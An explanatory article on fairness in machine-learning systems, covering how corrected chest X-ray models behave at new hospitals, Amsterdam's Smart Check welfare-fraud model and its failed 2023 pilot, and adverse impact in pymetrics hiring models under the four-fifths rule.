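- **Reweighting groups.** The simplest version shows the model images from small groups more often. Another version keeps checking which group has the highest error and gives that group's images more weight. (Amsterdam also used reweighting, on its welfare check.)
- **Removing demographic information.** A second model tries to guess the patient's group from the first model's features. Training rewards the first model for predicting disease correctly and for making the second model guess wrongly. Eventually the features reveal little about the group. A variant does this separately for patients with and without the disease, so that a real difference in disease rates can remain.

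The ordinary and corrected models both worked well on Boston images. When ordinary models checked for enlarged hearts, the share of cases they missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected models closed this gap while keeping about the same AUC.

But AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and other measures got worse. Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration, the same conflict that divided ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores. Both scores combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds.

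### What happened at other hospitals

Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well in eight of the 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute that the researchers looked at. The relationship was positive but weak in three, and in the other five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs by sex and race.

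One model was moved in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. The gap at a new hospital is the old gap plus the difference between the groups' changes in error. A developer can remove the old gap before selling a model but can't easily predict how each group's error will change.

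The researchers then compared several rules for choosing a model when a developer has only its own data, testing them across 42 combinations of new dataset, condition and demographic attribute. On average, choosing the model that held the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps on the new datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Among the training methods, removing demographic information worked best.

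This fits the heart clinic example, in which the model that ignored age was equally accurate at both hospitals. But the advantage is only an average, and the evidence is weaker than it looks from the reported p-values, some of which are below 10⁻⁹⁰. Those p-values appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 results, so they don't measure how reliably the rule would work at other hospitals.

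### Levelling down

The gap between two groups can shrink because a model has improved for the worse-served group or because it now does worse for the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary system that screens for future lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop the disease.

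| | Black patients found | White patients found | Gap | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Flag more Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| Then flag fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Make the model worse for everyone | 55 | 55 | 0 | 90 |

Flagging more Black patients finds ten more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If flagging even more of them would cause too many false alarms, the hospital can close the remaining gap only by missing ten more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody. Judged by the size of the gap, the last two rows are equally fair, and both are fairer than the second.

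Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that ordinary fairness methods lead to this because they are designed to find the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate solution usually raises some uncertain predictions in one group and lowers some in the other. They found this pattern when they ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. Developers often report only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

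Image models can show the pattern in the last row. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues trained models on celebrity photographs and added a penalty for unequal error rates. As the gap narrowed, accuracy fell for every group, including the group with the lowest accuracy.

Their explanation is that large image models fit their training images almost perfectly, so every group's training error is close to zero and a rule that equalizes training errors has nothing to correct. The gap between groups appears only on new images. It comes mostly from variance, the part of the error that more data can reduce, as Chen and colleagues found. Making the model worse can still narrow the gap, because a model that guesses at random has the same error rates for every group. Zietlow and colleagues instead generated synthetic images for the worst-served groups, which made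 the model more accurate for those groups.

The X-ray models in the Boston study seem to have avoided the worst of this. Yang and colleagues used the worst-served group's AUC on held-out images to decide when to stop training, and the corrections still looked good when they judged the models by that group's AUC.

### A minimum for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality between groups with a minimum standard for every group. A hospital could require its screening model to find at least 70% of future cancers in each group. It could meet that standard by flagging more Black patients, and would then have no reason to find fewer cancers in white patients. Zietlow and colleagues similarly recommend judging models by their accuracy for the worst-served group.

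A model that flags everyone would meet any minimum, because it finds 100% of cancers in every group, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that raising the worse-served group to parity typically lowers accuracy more than equalizing the groups at a level in between. Someone also has to set the minimum, which is a medical and moral judgment.

The case for equality is stronger when people share a fixed resource. Suppose 100 Black patients and 100 white patients equally need an urgent scan, but a hospital has only 100 places and gives 70 to white patients. Dividing the places equally would move 20 from white patients to Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept arguments of this kind and give the example of college sports, where women's teams may get fair funding only if the most privileged men's teams get less.

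The argument for equal treatment usually doesn't apply to diagnosis, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't prevent another patient from being diagnosed. But it does apply if a hospital uses an X-ray model to decide which images a radiologist reads first, because moving one patient up the queue moves someone else down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also allow levelling down as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the best-served group until it worked acceptably for everyone, though the patients affected might reasonably object.

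### Whether the findings hold for newer models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to their task. The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues mainly tested CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of disease labels. On 666 Stanford images, it detected several conditions about as accurately as three radiologists or better, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. It missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and the researchers found similar gaps in X-rays from other hospitals.

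In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether removing demographic information still helps. They took features from two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and erased the parts from which a linear model could predict age, sex or race. The table shows how much more often the resulting classifiers underdiagnosed each group of Stanford patients than the largest group in the same category (age, sex or race).

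| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
| RAD-DINO, under 40 | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| BiomedCLIP, 80 and over | −2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| BiomedCLIP, Black patients | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |
| RAD-DINO, Black patients | 10.6 points | 9.6 points |

This lowered AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so correcting a model at its original hospital can still have little effect on its overall performance. But only the improvements for younger patients are clear, and BiomedCLIP's change for Black patients could be due to chance. We also can't tell from these gaps whether younger patients were diagnosed better or the comparison group worse. In a collection from Bethesda, the original gaps were smaller and followed a different pattern, so Askari and Golnari did not combine the two sets of fairness results.

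Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, are more skeptical about removing demographic information. They found that foundation models' features clearly encode sex and race, but that linear classifiers barely use either to predict disease. Erasing race lowered AUC by 0.0015 on average, compared with 0.018 for heart failure. It also reduced the gap in AUC between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

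Part of this disagreement comes from how the two teams measured the gap. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues compared each group's AUC. If a model adds 0.1 to every young patient's "no finding" score because of their age, more sick young patients cross the threshold and are labeled healthy. The ranking of young patients by score doesn't change, so their AUC stays the same. Erasing age could therefore correct the errors at the threshold without changing the AUC gap. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also finds such differences at the shared threshold. However, neither team found a clear benefit from erasing race.

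Removing all demographic information can also remove some information about disease, according to *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026). In its test images, which the researchers had altered to widen the gap between the sexes, 31% of men's X-rays and 21% of women's showed fluid in the lungs. Features that look exactly the same for both sexes can't fully reflect that gap.

The most useful test for a hospital buying a model is to correct many models at one site and compare their fairness at another. None of these 2026 experiments repeated that test. Two 2025 studies did check corrected models on outside data, with encouraging results. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced the last layer of an X-ray model with a different kind of classifier and selected extra images for training. This reduced gaps between groups on both familiar data and data from another hospital.

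*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline the heart in MRI scans. Cropping the images to the heart made the models more accurate for both groups on external data. The original model was biased on internal data but showed no significant bias on the external data, so a gap between groups can also disappear when a model is used in a new setting.

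The finding that fairness varies between hospitals has therefore held up better than any single remedy. A developer with no outside data can reasonably choose a model that encodes little demographic information, but this can't replace testing on the new hospital's patients. In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require companies to test medical AI on outside data. They recommended that hospitals keep monitoring results for each demographic group once a model is in use. A small hospital may need years to collect enough cases from its smaller groups to detect a gap of three percentage points.

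## Amsterdam's welfare check: a fairness target met in testing and missed in use

The X-ray models became unfair at new hospitals, but a fairness correction can also fail in the city that developed it. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain errors. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality too often, so the city's data scientists corrected it. When the city tried the corrected model on new applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

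### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. An investigation can delay money that people badly need. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025; republished by the Pulitzer Center) reports that investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

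The city started designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city estimated that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

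Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam consulted outside experts, tested its model for bias and disclosed the code to journalists. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

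### How the model worked

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, past benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. This let staff see how much each fact raised or lowered an applicant's score.

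The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government database.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted its labels were open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to treat foreign applicants' mistakes as suspicious, the model would have learned the same pattern, and a test against the same labels would have counted its flags as correct.

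### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, roughly what one would expect from the training records. They also imply that the model classified 60% of Dutch applicants correctly and 58% of non-Dutch applicants, slightly fewer than if it had flagged every non-Dutch applicant.

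The model was unfair to Dutch people by the false discovery rate, since a larger share of its flags against them was wrong, and unfair to non-Dutch people by the other three measures. The city chose the measure that Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm and that every group should bear an equal part of it. They thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable people.

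A drawback of the city's measure is that a group with a larger share of people who warrant investigation has a smaller share whom the model can wrongly flag. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the city's target exactly but still flagged 34% of the non-Dutch people who had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 26% of such Dutch people.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reviewed the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch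 people more often.

### Reweighting the training data

The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others during training. The standard method has four steps, shown here with invented numbers.

1. Count the cases by group and label. Say the records cover 600 people with a Western nationality, of whom 300 were worth investigating, and 400 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 240 were.
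2. Work out what the counts would be if nationality and label were unrelated. Overall, 54% of people were worth investigating, so the counts would be 324 and 216.
3. Divide each of these by the real count to get a weight. Western cases worth investigating get a weight of 1.08, and non-Western ones get 0.90. For cases not worth investigating, the weights are 0.92 and 1.15.
4. Retrain the model with these weights. Both groups now appear to have a base rate of 54%, so the model gains less from inputs that mostly reveal nationality.

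Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same pattern. It corrected only for nationality and made no attempt to correct other gaps.

Reweighting removes the link between group and label from the training data. This doesn't directly equalize the false positive share, so the developer has to check how it affects wrong flags. In the city's test, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Guo and colleagues report that internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, but they don't say which kind of accuracy the city measured.

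### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and the share of investigations that found a problem changed little.

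The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on false positives, because more investigations with about the same success rate should produce more of them. Both could be right if "false positives" refers to the share of investigations that were needless, and that share fell slightly.

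Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What a higher threshold could have fixed

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising it. The model's scores overstate real risk if people worth investigating were more common in the training data than in real use. If they made up half of the training data but only 7% of people in real use, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real risk of about 9%. To flag only people with a real risk above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

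This calculation is rough, because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may not be the share worth investigating, and real applicants probably also differed from the people in the training data in other ways. But it shows that a threshold that looks strict in training can be very loose in use.

With a higher threshold, a larger share of the flags would probably also have been correct, as long as the model ranked people reasonably well. Even at the low threshold, flagging more people with the same success rate would have found more faulty applications in total. So the city might have been able to fix the model's effectiveness.

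The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. There are at least two possible explanations, but nobody has tested either. The data scientists had based their correction on past investigations, and the same weights could have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023. Investigators may also have been more inclined to clear women and Dutch people, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. The model's errors in the pilot were biased in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors had been, which fits this second explanation.

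### How much could be chance

A third possibility is that some of the reversal was due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women identically. If it wrongly flagged twice as many people, 160 men and 196 women, chance would produce such a gap only 3% of the time.

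Lighthouse Reports also analyzed eight ways of dividing applicants, by gender, nationality, parenthood and several age limits. With eight independent comparisons, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one gap looked statistically significant by accident. (The real comparisons overlapped, so the chance was lower.)

Lighthouse Reports calls the nationality gap in the pilot substantial but gives no margin of error, so it was reasonable for the city to call the analysis inconclusive. In the first example above, the city would need about 6,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between men and women. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have provided enough applications.

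### Whether reducing one bias always increases another

After reweighting, the gap in false positives by nationality shrank, but the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports argues that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another.

The impossibility results from the COMPAS dispute show that an imperfect model can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but several gaps can still shrink together. The next table shows the first model's gaps in percentage points, with positive numbers where non-Dutch people do worse, and then the gaps after two hypothetical changes. In one, the city drops 8% of non-Dutch applicants from the flagged list, half of whom it had flagged wrongly. In the other, the model makes half as many mistakes of each kind in both groups.

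| | First model | Fewer non-Dutch flags | Half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| False discovery rate | −6.3 | −9.2 | −1.1 |

Dropping flags closes the gap the city cared about and narrows two others, but it makes the false discovery rate even less equal, as Lighthouse Reports found. A better model narrows all four gaps, even with the same base rates. The claim describes Amsterdam's correction well, but it doesn't hold in every case. A city will run into the conflict if it can only move mistakes from one group to another, but it may avoid much of the conflict if it can make fewer mistakes.

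Smart Check was far from perfectly accurate, but better predictions may not have been possible with only 15 inputs, 3,400 training cases, and labels that depended on staff's opinions.

### Parents and other hidden groups

The correction for nationality also made the model less fair to parents. The false positive rate was already higher for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children.

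A model's errors can shift in this way when it relies less on one input and more on another. For example, if the number of past addresses partly reveals nationality, reweighting may make that number less useful. The model might then rely more on an applicant's housing situation, which could reveal who has children.

A model can also pass separate fairness tests for gender and nationality while treating some combinations of the two unfairly. For example, a model might wrongly flag 5 of 100 Dutch men, 15 of 100 Dutch women, 15 of 100 non-Dutch men and 5 of 100 non-Dutch women. It passes both tests because it wrongly flags 10% of men and 10% of women, and 10% of Dutch people and 10% of non-Dutch people. Yet Dutch women are three times as likely as non-Dutch women to face a needless investigation.

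The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering. They proposed training a model against an automated auditor that keeps searching for the subgroup the model treats worst, including subgroups defined by a combination of characteristics. Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against migrant women, and that if this were fixed too, the model could still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes.

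Small numbers limit how far this search can go. Dividing the pilot's 1,600 applicants by gender, nationality, parenthood and whether they were over 40 would create 16 subgroups of about 100 people each. If the model wrongly flagged 10 people in one subgroup, the true rate of wrong flags for that subgroup could plausibly be between 6% and 17%.

Fairness rules can harm subgroups as well as overlook them. Baumann identified cases in which a constraint meant to make decisions fairer left certain subgroups significantly worse off. An auditor should therefore compare results for as many groups as the data allow, before and after a correction, including groups the correction wasn't meant to affect.

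### What the measures leave out

Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department visited every applicant at home. That policy satisfied demographic parity, since the department investigated 100% of every group, but it also intruded on every applicant. Group fairness metrics don't account for how many investigations there are, how much harm each one does, or whether the city should be doing them at all.

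In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other inputs in response but carried on. De Zwart later asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

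Baumann helped Allegheny County in Pennsylvania build a similar system, which finds people who may need help with their rent and contacts them first. A false positive there would mostly waste some of the county's effort, whereas in Amsterdam it could lead to a stranger going through someone's bank statements.

Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned against modelling an algorithm without the institution around it, and against assuming that the best solution to a problem has to involve technology. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands' human rights institute, makes a related point about the law in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says these methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it, which population to compare people with or what the consequences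 are for those affected.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It argues that authorities build their own priorities into a system when they decide what it should predict, so even perfect data wouldn't make it neutral. It also objects to investigating people because they resemble past offenders rather than because of something they have done. Weerts partly agrees but thinks such systems could be acceptable in some cases if governments built them properly, although the cost may make it more sensible to prevent fraud instead.

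Amsterdam's defenders reply that the city still has to decide whom to investigate. When it ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said stopping was a decision to accept that bias. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct. The city also pointed out that national law requires it to punish people for mistakes, and a better algorithm wouldn't have changed that.

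This defense is a strong case for fixing the old process but a weaker one for Smart Check, which by Lighthouse Reports' account led to more people being investigated and was not clearly fairer. Amnesty International distinguishes profiling from acting on concrete evidence, such as an undeclared bank account, but its objection doesn't account for caseworkers who pick out applications on a hunch and may also be relying on stereotypes. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. The city has promised a report on bias among its own staff but has postponed it several times.

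### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits are high-risk, so a tool like Smart Check would probably count. Providers of high-risk systems must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce bias in their data. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric, so a city would still have to choose among the four measures in the first table.

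To look for bias, a provider may need data about people that it normally shouldn't record, such as their ethnicity. Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets providers use such sensitive data in exceptional cases, but only when it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough.

These rules do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply to systems like Smart Check from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to an October 2026 update to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

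The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official harmonized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management. Their standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, dates the current version to November 2026.

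The draft covers bias in data and bias from a model's design. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording could give organizations a lot of room to decide which gaps count. Amsterdam specified that it didn't want bias by nationality but never considered parents, so an auditor who checked only the city's specification would have missed the gap that reweighting made worse.

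Critics may have limited time to change the text. To speed up delayed AI standards, the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), decided to skip the final vote on some drafts if the public consultation goes well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18283, providers could start relying on its definition of bias before the bodies have answered objections to it.

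## Pymetrics hiring tests: passing overall, failing job by job

Amsterdam corrected a single model, but companies that sell hiring software build hundreds of models for different employers. The models' combined decisions can look fair even if some of the models treat one group much worse than another. This happened at pymetrics, whose tests screened job applicants for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

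### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. Pymetrics turned the results into a recommendation in four steps:

1. The employer chose at least 50 people who already did the job, and they played the games too.
2. Pymetrics used their results as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones.
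3. A model learned to tell the two apart and gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1.
4. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation. This was 58% of applicants for the average position, and employers probably rejected most of the others without anyone reading their applications.

Pymetrics used 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. The models were trained to predict whether someone resembled the current staff, not how well they would do the job. A model trained this way can favor one group without data on anyone's race, if most of the staff come from that group and its members tend to play the games differently. Pymetrics tried to prevent this by constraining models during training so that they recommended similar shares of each group. Outside researchers confirmed this for the seven models they inspected, in a study that pymetrics funded.

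### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators calculate a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. This can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

Small groups often have low ratios by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. They used this test, where p is the selection rate for the two groups combined and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants:

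z = difference in selection rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the true rates were equal, z would reach 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Suppose a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.75. With 40 applicants in each group, z is 1.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, z is 4.2, and the position shows adverse impact.

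### How the total hides failing jobs

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data. With so many applications, the gap can't be due to chance, but it is small enough to be allowed under the rule.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and the results look worse that way. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

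| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

At positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, the models recommended Black applicants about 29 percentage points less often than the most-favored group. Equal recommendation rates at all positions with adverse impact would have moved another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people to the next stage. As in the Amsterdam case, subgroups could fare even worse. Black women submitted 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

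Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the difference by imagining a tool that favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely recommends them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
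| Warehouse job | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one for white applicants and the other for Black applicants, but the total shows perfect equality.

Such neat cancellation was probably rare at pymetrics, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. More likely, the average diluted the disparities at failing positions, because about three-quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions that passed or were too small to test.

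Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80% of applicants from each group, and the model for another recommends 40% from each. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the first job, 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 72% for white applicants and 48% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

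Totals can also hide differences between the stages of a hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed candidates through seven stages at Barcelona's public employment agency. Men and women had similar results overall, but there were substantial disparities at individual stages. The agency couldn't easily investigate them because it lacked key information about how its supplier's software matched people to jobs.

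It is unclear why pymetrics' models failed after the company had tried to correct them, because Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how it developed them. The cause may be distribution shift, as with the X-ray models, since the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those whose results the company used to check the model.

### When a gap is more than noise

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 39 false alarms in 772 positions even if every model treated the groups identically. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 removes some but not all of these.

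Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the positions from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. With 100 positions, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005, the second smallest at most 0.001, and the tenth smallest at most 0.005. The last position on the list that meets its limit counts as significant, as do all those above it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, known as the false discovery rate, to at most 5%. Here the rate applies to positions instead of people.

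Correcting for multiple tests reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. For Hispanic applicants the number fell from 46 to 6, so most of the gaps for that group could have been noise. The uncorrected figures may still matter in court, because a regulator can investigate a single position, which involves only one test and so needs no correction.

An employer needs more than statistical significance to decide what to do about a gap. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, suggest considering the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to act on, the margin of error, and the number of relevant cases in the group. How much evidence is required also depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting. Depending on the result, they recommend correcting the model, monitoring it, collecting more data or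 doing nothing.

In the earlier example with 40 applicants per group, the true gap could plausibly be from 7 points in Black applicants' favor to 37 points against them, so the employer should probably collect more data. With 400 per group, the range is 8 to 22 points against them, which is a good reason to correct the model.

In simulations, Fan and Wang's method lowered the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. On real data, they could check only whether a recommendation stayed the same when they resampled the records, which doesn't show that the recommendation was right.

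Small gaps can also become convincing if they persist. Narla tested a monitor that adds up how far the gap in selection rates exceeds 11 percentage points in each period, and raises an alert when the total passes 10 points. One month with an 18-point gap adds 7 points, which isn't enough to trigger an alert, but six months in a row with 13-point gaps add 12 points, which is. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated changes, not on a system in use.

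### People whom every model rejects

Many of pymetrics' applicants applied to more than one employer that used its tests. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection.

If every position independently rejected 42% of its applicants, only about 3% of people would fail at four positions and 0.02% at ten. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than chance predicts for every number of applications. (Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. The 10% figure is much firmer, as it represents about 3,600.)

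Some of this comes from the system's design, because Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, and a model always gives the same score to the same results.

No metric computed on a single model can detect systemic rejection. Suppose two employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 16 applicants will be rejected by both, but if they use the same model, all 40 will be. Each employer's selection rate is 60% either way, and accuracy, error rates and the gaps between groups could also be identical. An employer can't calculate the overlap in rejections from its own records.

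A lawsuit against Workday, which also sells hiring software, involves a similar complaint. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, says that employers using the software passed him over for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability, according to HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. One employer's audit could show little about a pattern across 100 applications.

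Applying more widely would have helped pymetrics' applicants. The researchers had the company score 939 randomly chosen people with 495 of its models, and everyone got a recommendation from at least 52. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited people to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

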